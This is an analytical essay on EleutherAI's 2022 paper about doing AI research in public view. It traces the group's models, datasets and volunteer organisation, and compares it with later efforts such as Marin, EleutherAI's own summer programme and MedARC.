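# EleutherAI's 2022 paper "Going Beyond 'Open Science' to 'Science in the Open'" and its lessons for research done in public

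## What the paper is and what EleutherAI had built by 2022

EleutherAI is an AI research group that began in 2020 as a handful of volunteers on a Discord server, a free online chat space divided into topic channels. Anyone can join the server, read most of the members' messages and offer to help. In October 2022, members Jason Phang, Herbie Bradley, Leo Gao, Louis Castricato and Stella Biderman described two years of working this way in *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"*. Gao had co-founded the group, and Biderman had spent that summer planning its future as a non-profit institute.

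The paper is a few pages long and appeared as a preprint on 12 October 2022. EleutherAI presented it on 3 December, in a fifteen-minute talk and a poster, at the *Broadening Research Collaborations* workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers thought that free papers, courses and code give newcomers only limited help, because people learn research by doing it with others. They asked whether one could "make access to collaboration itself more open".

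Phang and his co-authors distinguish open science from science in the open. Open science, as most researchers use the phrase, means making the products of research freely available, such as the paper, data and code. Science in the open means opening the process as well, so that outsiders can watch the discussion, planning and failed attempts while the work is under way, and can join in. A company that works in private for a year and then releases everything is doing open science but not science in the open. EleutherAI does both and is much better known for what it has released, but Phang and his co-authors deliberately write about the process. Their case still relies on the products, because few people would care how a group on a chat server organised its research if nothing had come out of it.

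### The server and its members

In mid-2020, the company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-3. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI kept them private and let selected outsiders send queries to the model over the internet.

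Connor Leahy was on someone else's Discord server when he half-jokingly proposed building a rival, and another member replied "this but unironically". That July, according to EleutherAI's website, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded their own server to replicate GPT-3 in the open. They first called it LibreAI and soon renamed it after the Greek word for liberty. The founders did not expect to get very far, according to a retrospective on the first year (EleutherAI, 2021), but they had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

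Most of the early members came from outside machine learning. Those who wrote a few lines for the retrospective include a web developer, a front-end engineer, a mathematician, an undergraduate, a doctoral student and a couple of machine-learning engineers. The web developer, Laurence Golding, found the group through a Reddit post and then spent a month scraping and processing data. He is listed fourth on the group's first big paper.

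The volunteers could not supply compute, the processor time needed to train a model. Google lent the group specialised chips through a programme for researchers. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised enough graphics processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. Instead of paying, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Google's part in this puzzled Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in *Import AI 253* (2021) that Google was helping to spread such models while barely acknowledging it. He added that EleutherAI had at least published its reasons, and that he was glad to be able to read them even where he disagreed.

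### What the group had released

EleutherAI's first product was a dataset. OpenAI had neither released GPT-3's training text nor described it in much detail, so anyone who wanted to copy the model had to assemble their own. Most groups relied on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web whose quality varied. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined a filtered portion of Common Crawl with 21 other sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, program code and books (some of which later brought copyright trouble). The dataset went online around New Year 2021 and contained 825 GiB of English text. To test it, they trained models about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, on the Pile and on two Common Crawl datasets. The Pile-trained models predicted every component of the Pile better, as expected, but they also did better on separate benchmark tasks, which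 is stronger evidence of the dataset's value. Groups outside EleutherAI soon began using the Pile. The developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than any EleutherAI ever trained, privately confirmed to Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), the team behind *GPT-NeoX-20B*, that they had used it.

GPT-Neo followed on 21 March 2021, when EleutherAI put the weights of two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, online for anyone to download. The members had thought of these models as practice and had left them on a hard drive for months. By July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The models mattered because people without access to GPT-3 could now run and modify a model built on the same pattern.

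EleutherAI's volunteers released GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 after about five weeks of training on Google's chips. InfoQ (2021) reported that its accuracy on common tests was close to what OpenAI had published for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, though the full GPT-3 was nearly thirty times larger.

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, on CoreWeave's machines over the winter and published its weights on 9 February 2022. Black and colleagues argued that many interesting abilities appear only above a certain size, and that researchers outside a few companies therefore could not study them. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, which a query service does not provide.

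The remaining product is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs a model through a standard set of tests. Small choices in how to score a test can affect results more than the differences between models do. EleutherAI gives an example in its year-two retrospective, a later account of the period from mid-2021 to early 2023. On a well-known multiple-choice exam, one can check whether the model favours the letter of the right answer or its text. Switching from the letter to the text raised scores by about as much as moving from a model of 6.7 billion parameters to one of 175 billion. With a shared harness, two groups can at least make the same choice. EleutherAI itself now describes the harness as the standard tool for measuring open models, and it may well have stayed useful longer than any of the early models.

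### Were they the largest public models?

Phang and colleagues claim that each of these models was, at release, the largest public one of its kind. The claim depends heavily on what counts as the same kind. It can't apply to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, because OpenAI had already published the weights of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It can only apply to GPT-Neo 2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

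Megatron-11b is the difficult case for GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, released it in April 2020, according to the changelog of their software toolkit, fairseq. That was eleven months before GPT-Neo. It has 11 billion parameters, far more than either EleutherAI model. Like GPT-3, it writes text one piece at a time, and anyone could download it.

Phang and colleagues set *Megatron-11b* aside in a footnote. Black and colleagues had done the same, saying that the published code did not work and that they had "been told" the model did worse than GPT-J. On GPT-J's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, its developers wrote that several people had tried Megatron-11b's released weights and failed to reproduce the quality its makers reported. GPT-J's developers did not try to evaluate the model themselves. Meta's fairseq documentation for Megatron-11b, however, gives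 step-by-step instructions for reproducing a test perplexity of 10.54 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

So EleutherAI's members never measured the model they were discounting. They had their own failed attempt to run it, other people's failed attempts, and hearsay about its quality. That is a reasonable basis for claiming to have the largest public model that people could get to work, but not the largest public model overall.

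Whether other models count as rivals depends on definitions. Google's T5, which is also public and also has 11 billion parameters, is built to turn one text into another, so it can fairly be called a different kind of model. Pangu-α, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, is harder to exclude. Black and colleagues list it among public models of the GPT type and date it to 2021 without giving a month. EleutherAI's *GPT-J* page describes GPT-J as the largest public "GPT-3-style" model in the world, but if Pangu-α's weights were already out by June, that is true only for English.

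The claim for GPT-NeoX-20B is better supported. Black and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the largest *dense* autoregressive model with public weights. An autoregressive model writes each piece of text based on the pieces before it. A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few at a time. Meta had built a family of mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Leaving them out is reasonable because parameter counts are a poor way to compare the two types. In the model card, a data sheet for users, Meta's research lab FAIR puts the computation for its 1.1-trillion-parameter model at only 30% more than for a dense model with 6.7 billion. Black and colleagues also asserted that no public mixture-of-experts model performed as well as a dense one with 10 billion parameters. The previous largest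 public dense English model was one of Meta's, with 13 billion.

Later accounts drop the qualifiers, and the year-two retrospective calls GPT-NeoX-20B the largest freely and publicly available language model in the world as of February 2022. The retrospective adds that by the end of 2022 the model had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest public model matched GPT-3 in size. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a comparison of 30 models published in November 2022, supports this by listing two far larger models, OPT with 175 billion parameters and BLOOM with 176 billion, as open for download. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were both among the 30, so outside researchers still thought them worth testing.

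### What the authors argue, and on what evidence

Phang and colleagues see three benefits in doing research in public: conversation, because people who would never otherwise meet can discuss work in progress; collaboration, because readers can become contributors; and community, because some of those people stay. They also see three drawbacks. Volunteers are unreliable, other researchers may scoop the group by publishing the same idea first, and some information should not be public. They cite a precedent from 2001, when forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over its publisher's restrictions on access and pointed colleagues to a new, free journal. The episode shows that researchers in this field have changed their habits before, but the editors wanted free access to finished articles, which is open science in the ordinary sense. They weren't asking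 to read authors' discussions or failed drafts, so the precedent applies to science in the open only by analogy.

The paper also claims that EleutherAI was unusually concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The concern was real and predated the paper. In its first retrospective, the group called alignment possibly the most important problem of our lifetimes and named safety research as a main reason for building large models. Its members later ran reading groups on the subject, and some won prizes in an alignment research contest. But the paper doesn't compare EleutherAI with other groups, so it doesn't show that this concern was unusual. The claim also came at an awkward time, because several of the members most committed to alignment had left during 2022 for OpenAI or for Conjecture, a company that Leahy co-founded. By the group's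 own later account, these departures left it poorly placed for alignment work, apart from research into how models function internally.

The paper's evidence is recollection and anecdote. The authors do not count how many people took part, how many dropped out or how many projects failed, and they have no comparison group of similar researchers working in private. A claim such as "volunteers are unreliable" therefore comes with no indication of how unreliable they are, or compared with whom. The authors also had reason to want the project to succeed. In the year-two retrospective, EleutherAI describes research in public view as a crucial part of its "impact and marketing strategy", and when the paper appeared the group was trying to draw people back after a quiet spell. Their testimony could still be accurate, since insiders know things that no survey would turn up, and they volunteered three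 drawbacks.

In the next talk in the same workshop session, *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2022) took a different approach. They interviewed leaders of three open AI groups and traced how members find, join and contribute to each one. Leaders are insiders too, but comparing three groups at least shows which habits are peculiar to one of them. The closest thing to a count for EleutherAI is in the preface to its year-two retrospective, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, which credits members with 28 papers, dozens of trained models and 10 codebases in eighteen months. These are all finished work, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of projects people started on the server, which the paper doesn't give.

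## How to run a research project in public view

People join EleutherAI without applying, by deciding to call themselves members. Phang and colleagues want as few barriers as possible, because someone who can already see the plans and the code needs little help to start contributing. But members haven't formally agreed to do anything, which later made it hard to keep people on a project.

The server has general channels for discussion and separate channels for active projects. Only a few channels, for administration and moderation, are private. There aren't many general channels, so several conversations often run through the same one at once. EleutherAI admits that this can be chaotic, but accepts it because people overhear each other, pick up ideas and find out who is working on what, much as they would wandering the halls of a laboratory.

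Busy groups eventually outgrow a single channel. By June 2021 a channel for biology had attracted so many people that EleutherAI moved it to its own server. In late 2022 the channel for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, also became crowded. Nearly a dozen people were writing papers on the subject, and EleutherAI gave them a new section with several channels.

Members do almost everything in writing, including planning and arguing about research. Their few regular voice sessions are mostly reading groups and casual chat. Writing lets people in different time zones take part without being awake at the same time, and newcomers can search the record to find out how a project reached its present state. Phang and colleagues also credit Discord's association with gaming for a relaxed tone, in which researchers post half-supported guesses and failed experiments that they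 would leave out of a paper.

"Going Beyond 'Open Science' to 'Science in the Open'" doesn't mention the obvious drawback that a chat log keeps everything in the order people typed it. Unless someone writes up a conclusion, a later reader has to search for it among the jokes. EleutherAI's retrospectives quote the chat at length, so the record is at least usable by people who were there.

### From an idea to an announcement

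A project usually starts when a member wants to try an idea prompted by a new paper or by an unresolved question from an earlier project. The member runs the first experiments alone. If they attract enough interest, the member recruits volunteers, and once the group has worked out what the project involves, it can ask for a share of EleutherAI's compute. This order reserves the shared compute for ideas that somebody has already tried on a small scale, but it also makes the riskiest stage depend on one person's spare time and equipment.

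The project may then get its own channel. Its members work there, but other people read it too, so it doubles as an informal newsletter and sometimes brings in an expert or a spare machine. When the work is finished, the group announces it to the whole server. It doesn't announce unfinished work, so anyone who follows only the announcements sees only successes and has to search the channels for the rest.

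Phang and colleagues think the speed of this process improves discussion, because people argue more seriously about an idea when they expect someone to test it soon.

*Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"* calls the process "entirely grassroots", but that no longer fully describes it. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. The one from EleutherAI said that members still start and run their own projects in Discord channels. But a core team makes the final decisions on the group's training software and evaluation harness, because dozens of outside users depend on the software and thousands on the harness, and a careless change could break their work. If the staff have no time for a project that someone suggests, they may ask that person to lead it.

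### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

The largest model EleutherAI had trained in this way by 2022 was GPT-NeoX-20B. The deal with CoreWeave for processors required very little extra, because EleutherAI already planned to publish the weights and make a smaller version.

By the summer of 2021 the volunteers had code that could handle a model the size of GPT-3, but nothing to run it on because of a worldwide shortage of graphics processors. Leahy joked in the chat that the date slipped by a week every time someone asked for it.

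CoreWeave eventually supplied twelve servers with eight processors each. The volunteers spent two weeks getting the network between the servers to work properly, ran their final checks, heard no objections and started training. They wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, but they had forgotten about storage and the disk was too small. Stopping the run seemed riskier than carrying on, so they decided to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

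They had hoped to release the model at the end of 2021. But it was still improving after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they started a second pass and stopped in late January. EleutherAI's year-two retrospective gives the total as 400 billion tokens, but Black and colleagues report 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion.

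On 2 February 2022 the group announced the model and promised the weights for 9 February. It rarely commits to dates, and in the retrospective it explains this one as extra motivation. A week of frantic writing and testing followed. In the announcement, EleutherAI (2022) gave a different reason, saying it was holding the weights back for seven days to thank the donors of its compute. During those days people could use the model through GooseAI, a service from CoreWeave and a partner company, which CoreWeave (2022) advertised to businesses on the day of the announcement. CoreWeave neither paid nor received money, but it got a week's head start. That seems a small but real concession for a model EleutherAI could not have trained otherwise.

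### Did many eyes find the bugs?

Phang and colleagues argue that working in public also improves quality, citing the open-source maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The maxim comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a book about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. It means that if enough people look at a program, somebody will find each fault easy to fix.

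The GPT-NeoX-20B run offers little support for this. While the model was training, its developers left the live log, a web page of charts, open to the public and told nobody, because they were curious who would notice. As far as they know, the first outsider to notice it was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whose post other users ignored. People started asking about the model only after 4chan users rediscovered the run more than a week later, on 18 November 2021.

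The developers made at least one mistake in the model's design. Each layer contains two blocks that run side by side, and both were supposed to use the same rescaled input, but the code rescaled the input separately for each block. By the time the team noticed, training had gone too far to start again. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake didn't affect performance. Black and colleagues reported it themselves.

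A worse bug affected the scores. The team had split the model into pieces to train it across many processors, and the code that rejoined them damaged the model slightly. EleutherAI's first announcement therefore reported that the model did worse than Meta's 13-billion-parameter model on standard text-completion tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The group itself found the bug and used the undamaged version for its paper. Months later, the group was still getting questions from people who had heard that the model was a disappointment.

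The group overcorrects slightly, however, when it says in the retrospective that the unfavourable comparison on those tests was simply untrue. The original report was right about HellaSwag, though wrong about the model in general. Once the bug was fixed, Black and colleagues found that their model beat Meta's on 22 of 32 evaluations but still trailed by four standard deviations on HellaSwag, a result they called "largely inexplicable".

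Publishing the details makes some errors easy to find if someone checks. In the text of their paper, Black and colleagues give the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, as 0.97E-5. The configuration table in the appendix gives a figure ten times larger. Anyone who compares the two can see that the text is wrong, but only because Black and colleagues published the full settings. The mismatch in the token count is just as easy to spot with a calculator.

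I think the maxim fits ordinary software better because users run the program. When it fails, they have a reason to look for the cause and can test a fix. People following the GPT-NeoX-20B project couldn't repeat months of training on 96 processors to see whether a change helped.

The team also saved a partly trained checkpoint every thousand steps and offered the checkpoints to anyone who asked, so that other researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. By the time of the retrospective, it had received no serious requests. Cost may explain this better than lack of interest, since running even one copy took two high-end graphics cards. When EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of mostly smaller models designed for this kind of study, two papers cited it within a week.

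The interviews by Linåker and colleagues suggest that the problem is general. Most of the developers they spoke to worked little with outsiders before releasing a model, because training takes rare expertise, expensive machines and a lot of planning, and because some companies keep their methods secret. The EleutherAI developer said that outsiders seldom contribute to the group's training software, and that those who do mostly use it professionally. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation with its own Discord server, counts about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones. Its internal team does most of the training, while volunteers have built tools for collecting data and answered more than 60,000 survey questions about toxic text.

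Linåker and colleagues conclude that projects tend to work, in Raymond's terms, like a cathedral while training a model and like a bazaar after releasing it. They can't tell from their sample how common either pattern is, because they started from the most downloaded models, found no community projects among their first picks, and added some they already knew about. Still, the division helps explain EleutherAI's experience. Outsiders are most useful where they can take on a small piece of work and check the result on their own machines.

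### Was EleutherAI the only major lab working this way?

Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI was, to their knowledge, the only major research lab to work mainly in public. In an appendix, they compare it with three other groups. BigScience, the collaboration behind the BLOOM model, used an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which builds open datasets of images and text, had a public Discord server, but it also used private threads and a second, private server, where it did much of its research before showing it to anyone. ML Collective mainly trained researchers and connected them with one another, so Phang and colleagues see it as more of a hub than a lab.

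BigScience was less exclusive than "invitation-only" suggests. According to Linåker and colleagues, its organisers first approached 200 to 300 people and then issued an open invitation, which drew about 1,000 participants. Joining was therefore fairly easy, although outsiders could not watch the work. Power was less widely spread than membership. Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the project, had between 12 and 45 people working on it full-time, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. The EleutherAI developer thought BigScience had relied too much on committees, which took "a lot of work, a lot of time".

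The claim is plausible if it means that anyone could read along while a sizeable group did its research. It would be much weaker as a claim about how many outsiders took part, since BigScience involved over a thousand people and EleutherAI published no comparable figure.

Phang and colleagues also call EleutherAI "radically novel" in the paper's abstract, which is harder to defend. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him prove a theorem in the comments, which became the Polymath Project. A few years earlier the chemist Jean-Claude Bradley had started posting his laboratory's notebook online as the work went along, including failed experiments, and called this open notebook science. Neither was a machine-learning lab, and Phang and colleagues don't discuss them. Polymath also had an advantage over EleutherAI, because a reader with the right training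 can check a step in a proof without special equipment.

### Marin, a later attempt with paid staff

The closest later attempt at research in public is Marin, a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It launched publicly in May 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter model. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process of developing a model as well as the finished model. Like EleutherAI, Marin has a Discord server and invites anyone to contribute.

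Marin's records are much tidier. The project logs its experiments as GitHub issues, which are numbered discussion pages attached to its code, and promises to share its mistakes as they happen. A typical entry in its *Selected Experiment Reports* links to the issue and the run's log, then gives the conclusion in a line or two, such as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." A newcomer can find out what the team tried and decided without reading weeks of chat.

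In June 2025 the team began training a model with 32 billion parameters. After about 70,000 steps the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, kept jumping upwards. Some people following the run told the team that it was doomed, and others said the jumps looked acceptable, according to Marin's retrospective. An outside researcher suggested skipping suspicious updates. The team tried that and several ideas of its own, but the jumps continued. At 80,000 steps the team changed the model's design, adding a normalisation step that other labs had reported to be helpful, and the jumps stopped.

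Here outside observers did pay attention, and several of the people Marin thanks for advice are well-known specialists. But they disagreed about whether anything was wrong, and the fix that worked was one the team had considered before the run and decided it didn't need.

The team found two later faults itself. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a mathematics test, which prompted the team to investigate. Questions from the test had leaked into the training data in a different format, and this mismatch made the model do much worse on the test. The method of shuffling the data was also faulty. The team discarded the last stage of training, about a trillion tokens, and repeated it with cleaner data and a better shuffle. The finished model had trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens.

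By that summer Marin was down to one full-time research engineer, with a few doctoral students giving advice. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a post on the company's blog, the Marin team says that the engineer kept the run going while mostly working on other things. The team gives much of the credit to Google's chips, but Google supplied them, so some of the praise may be politeness. The system that recorded every setting, dataset and code version clearly mattered, since it let one person change course several times without losing track. Marin had this software and someone whose job it was to look after the run, while EleutherAI had relied on volunteers remembering to empty a disk.

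In 2026 Marin went further and began publishing predictions before its large runs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) reports that the team forecast a final loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and that the finished model had a lower loss. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team also forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, based on much smaller models using a three-hundredth of the compute. Like EleutherAI's audience, outsiders can't repeat runs of this size, but they can quickly compare a published forecast with the result, without special hardware.

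## How to keep volunteers and finish projects

Marin could make one engineer responsible for a training run, but nobody on EleutherAI's server was required to do any work. Under this arrangement, Phang and colleagues saw some newcomers with little background in computer science and none in research become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. They also saw other members lose interest partway through, or deliver their share late or not at all, so everyone else on the project had to wait for them.

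Both observations could easily be true. A server with no admissions process will attract a few people who are far better than their CVs suggest, along with many who overestimate how much time they have. But people who went on to lead projects are easier to remember than people who posted a couple of times and left. Many regulars only talked and never joined a project. Phang and colleagues count that as a benefit, because people could do less for a while without leaving.

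"Going Beyond 'Open Science' to 'Science in the Open'" says that EleutherAI has been fortunate to have motivated members and high-profile projects. It says that in the long run the group must find ways to "encourage, maintain and reward" good contributions, but it doesn't propose any.

Volunteers also tend to finish the interesting part of a project first. In July 2021, six days after OpenAI released a set of image models, a member worked out how to steer them with written descriptions. But members took about a year to write the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, an earlier text-to-image system they had built that spring. By then, according to EleutherAI, people had used the system a billion times. Leahy concluded that you can't get people to do boring work they dislike unless you pay them.

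### The lull of 2022

In its year-two retrospective, EleutherAI describes an "identity crisis" from April to July 2022, just after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. Activity fell so far that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over.

Most of the people who had led EleutherAI were working somewhere else. Leahy and Sid Black had founded Conjecture. Louis Castricato was setting up CarperAI, a lab for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Leo Gao joined OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, one of the two developers of GPT-J. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with text-to-image experience. Stella Biderman stayed, but she and another member became heavily involved in BigScience. Around the end of the year, Conjecture had 18 full-time staff, and CarperAI had 13 and more than 40 volunteers. So plenty of people were willing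 to do this kind of work, some of them still for free.

People came to EleutherAI's server because interesting research was going on there. When the leaders took their research elsewhere, members who wanted to be near it followed, which gave the remaining members less reason to stay. EleutherAI calls this a vicious cycle. Phang and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which visible research attracts other researchers, whose suggestions make the server more worth visiting. If the group grew so quickly this way, it could also shrink quickly. The volunteers had mainly each other's company to keep them there, without the contracts and salaries that can hold a business's staff for a while after several senior people leave.

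The departures may be only part of the explanation. The group had just finished its biggest project, and other organisations released much larger public models during 2022, so the original reason for the server was becoming less urgent. EleutherAI says there were a couple of reasons and that the departures were the main one.

Phang and colleagues mention none of this in their paper, published that October. They write that EleutherAI had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of its early members", which may well be true, since those members had expected very little. But two of the five authors, Gao and Castricato, are on the retrospective's list of people who had moved on. The paper describes CarperAI as a new lab within EleutherAI, but in the preface to the retrospective a few months later, EleutherAI counted Castricato among those who had left to start their own organisations.

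The omission matters to anyone thinking of copying the model. The paper warns about individuals who drift away from a project, which a project leader can plan for by giving two people the same task. In 2022 the leaders themselves left for jobs that the server had helped them get, and planning within a single project can't do much about that.

### Bringing the work back

Biderman eventually agreed with Leahy that the group was too chaotic. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, she thought the problem was that the group taught people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. Leahy responded by starting a company. Biderman had offers from companies, but she wanted to keep working on open-source AI, so she planned a non-profit instead.

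Her first step, from August 2022, was to move existing projects onto the server, where visitors could see them. This took little effort because it required no new ideas or teams. She thought the main problem was getting people to work on the server again, so she opened a channel there for Pythia, her project on how models change during training. She also persuaded two other researchers, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to use the server to run projects that were already under way.

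Doing research in public brought in at least one contributor, Nora Belrose, who got involved after a friend told her about the research in the Pythia channel. She took over and revived the Tuned Lens, a tool for reading what a model would predict partway through its calculations. Three people, including Biderman, had developed it early in 2022, but the work stalled because one of them started a company and the others were busy. Belrose also added several projects of her own. This is only one case, but it matches what Phang and colleagues say should happen when research is visible.

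BigScience, one of the distractions that had drawn volunteers away from the server, also helped Pythia. Biderman had met Hailey Schoelkopf through it, and Schoelkopf was one of the two people whose work got the models finished. Volunteers who left also sometimes stayed involved. Gao kept joining the server's alignment discussions after he moved to OpenAI.

Biderman then helped current and former core contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had hired away the image researchers, provided support that the group calls critical. It also gave EleutherAI processor time on its cluster, according to LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

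EleutherAI says that "slowly but surely, the plan worked", and the number of people writing interpretability papers that winter supports this. It is hard to tell which part of the plan worked because the new channels, the part-time pay and the extra compute all arrived within a few months. ChatGPT also came out that November, and interest in language models rose everywhere.

### Does pay keep people?

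Early in 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute. It said its biggest obstacle was that most contributors could not keep doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the institute, and its board would include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a researcher Biderman had met through BigScience. The backers were Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud company Lambda Labs, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Biderman told TechCrunch that a full-time staff could take on longer and more involved projects than volunteers could. Asked about commercial donors, she said that having several made the institute more independent than having one.

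The announcement also said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. It didn't say the institute employed all of them, and some may have been paid by other organisations. So the fact that EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff in late 2026 doesn't show that the institute has shrunk.

Salaries removed the need for a second job, but they didn't stop people leaving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put the institute's annual budget at under $3 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been hiring away its employees at three or four times their pay. Biderman had turned down an investor who promised to raise $100 million if the institute gave up its non-profit status. The institute therefore faces the same competition for people as the volunteer group did in 2022. It has still lasted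 nearly four years, perhaps because when someone leaves, their colleagues still have jobs there and can take over unfinished work.

The balance between staff and volunteers has changed a great deal. EleutherAI says its 15 staff work with "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators, so staff now make up about half of the regular contributors. In early 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the institute had hundreds of volunteers, but that figure probably includes people who help occasionally.

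EleutherAI still makes little distinction between employees and volunteers on its server, but the server has become less welcoming to beginners. EleutherAI now says that the community is for researchers, and asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that even members outside a project felt welcome to ask questions and make suggestions, and that aspiring researchers were easy to absorb. Anyone can still read the discussion, but EleutherAI has cut back the time that experienced people spend answering beginners, a burden that Phang and colleagues never mentioned. The change must also make it harder for a complete novice to end up leading a project within weeks.

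### A summer programme for beginners

In August 2025 EleutherAI ran its first Summer of Open AI Research, a separate programme in which people with little research experience joined projects led by mentors. The idea came from a chat in the server's off-topic channel. Members had noticed that many newcomers were eager to help, often with no research experience, and that the group had no way of getting them started. They organised the programme at short notice and without a budget.

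The organizers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. After what they call a somewhat chaotic review, they accepted 142 people, or at most 28% of applicants. Twelve projects started, and two stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 people were still active, or 70% of those accepted.

The failed projects may explain much of the dropout. The 12 projects had 142 people in total, or about 12 each. If the two failed projects were of average size and none of their members moved to another project, they account for about 24 of the 43 people lost. Roughly five out of six people on the other ten projects would then have stayed to the end. This estimate is rough because EleutherAI doesn't give the sizes of the projects, but it suggests that choosing workable projects could matter as much as choosing reliable people.

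The 70% can't be compared directly with ordinary volunteering on the server. The organisers had turned away most applicants, presumably the least suitable ones. The programme also lasted about a month, with a known end date, while GPT-NeoX-20B took about a year and Pythia nearly as long. If 30% of the people on a longer project left every month, about 16 of the original 142 would remain after six months. The real number would probably be higher, since the least committed people tend to leave first. But a month is too short to show whether anyone will stay for the dull parts of a long project.

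Stricter selection seems to go with less dropout. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* covers a training course in technical AI safety that received 571 applications and made 30 offers. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Selection isn't the only reason, because ARENA is full-time and people normally attend in person, so it is much harder to drift away than on a chat server.

By May 2026, at least four papers from the first summer programme had been accepted at conference workshops, and a few more were under submission. For most of the participants involved, it was their first publication. Some kept working for months after the programme ended to finish the papers. The four papers list 27 authors in total, including some mentors, so fewer than one in five of the people accepted onto the programme were authors. That is still a good result for an event with no budget, though workshop papers are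 usually easier to get accepted than papers in a conference's main programme. Some participants said the experience had helped them get a job or a place on another research programme, which was probably why many of them took part.

The 2026 round ran for five weeks. EleutherAI's web page *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects with room for 26 to 71 people in total, or at most four or five per project on average, compared with about 12 the year before. Most projects state how many hours a week they require, from 6 to 30, and all say what participants should already know. Research experience isn't necessary, but nearly every project asks for Python, and most want some practice with PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. Someone with a minimal computing background, like the newcomers Phang and colleagues remembered, would struggle to get in.

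So far the page lists three papers from 2026, all at workshops during that year's NeurIPS conference. It gives no figures for applicants or dropouts. Before the round began, the organisers said they expected to keep a smaller share of participants than in 2025.

### Advice from MedARC

Tanishq Abraham also left EleutherAI to start his own group, MedARC, which works on medical AI and, like EleutherAI, runs its projects on a public Discord server. Paul Scotti's September 2025 guide, *How to structure open science collaborations online*, draws on his experience leading projects at MedARC. He cites Phang and colleagues and shares their enthusiasm for science in the open, but he thinks the problems of managing it often outweigh the benefits in practice.

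Scotti mainly recommends a committed project lead, ideally someone who would be doing the work anyway, such as a doctoral student writing a thesis on it. The lead should do a large share of the research as well as organise it, and should post results as soon as they come in, because volunteers who hear nothing assume the project has been abandoned. At EleutherAI, whoever had the idea for a project started it, and Phang and colleagues don't discuss whether that person could stay until the end. Scotti would ask about this at the start. If the lead is only free for the summer, the project needs a successor or a different lead.

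Scotti is also much stricter with newcomers. They should first watch a group video call without speaking, then do a small "gatekeeping" task, such as reproducing one of the project's analyses. They get no private tutorials or compute until they finish that task. The barrier is low, but unlike Phang and colleagues, Scotti wants one, to find out who will come back before anyone spends time helping them. Essential work goes to people who have already proved dependable, and often to the lead. New volunteers get useful but non-essential tasks, so that little is lost if they disappear. He is happy for two people to do an important task separately.

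EleutherAI did almost everything in writing, but Scotti wants a video call every week, or at least every two weeks. Members report what they have done and agree on who will do what next, and someone writes it up in a shared document. This makes it harder for members to drop out unnoticed. The calls are inconvenient for people in some time zones, so he suggests rotating the hour or holding two calls.

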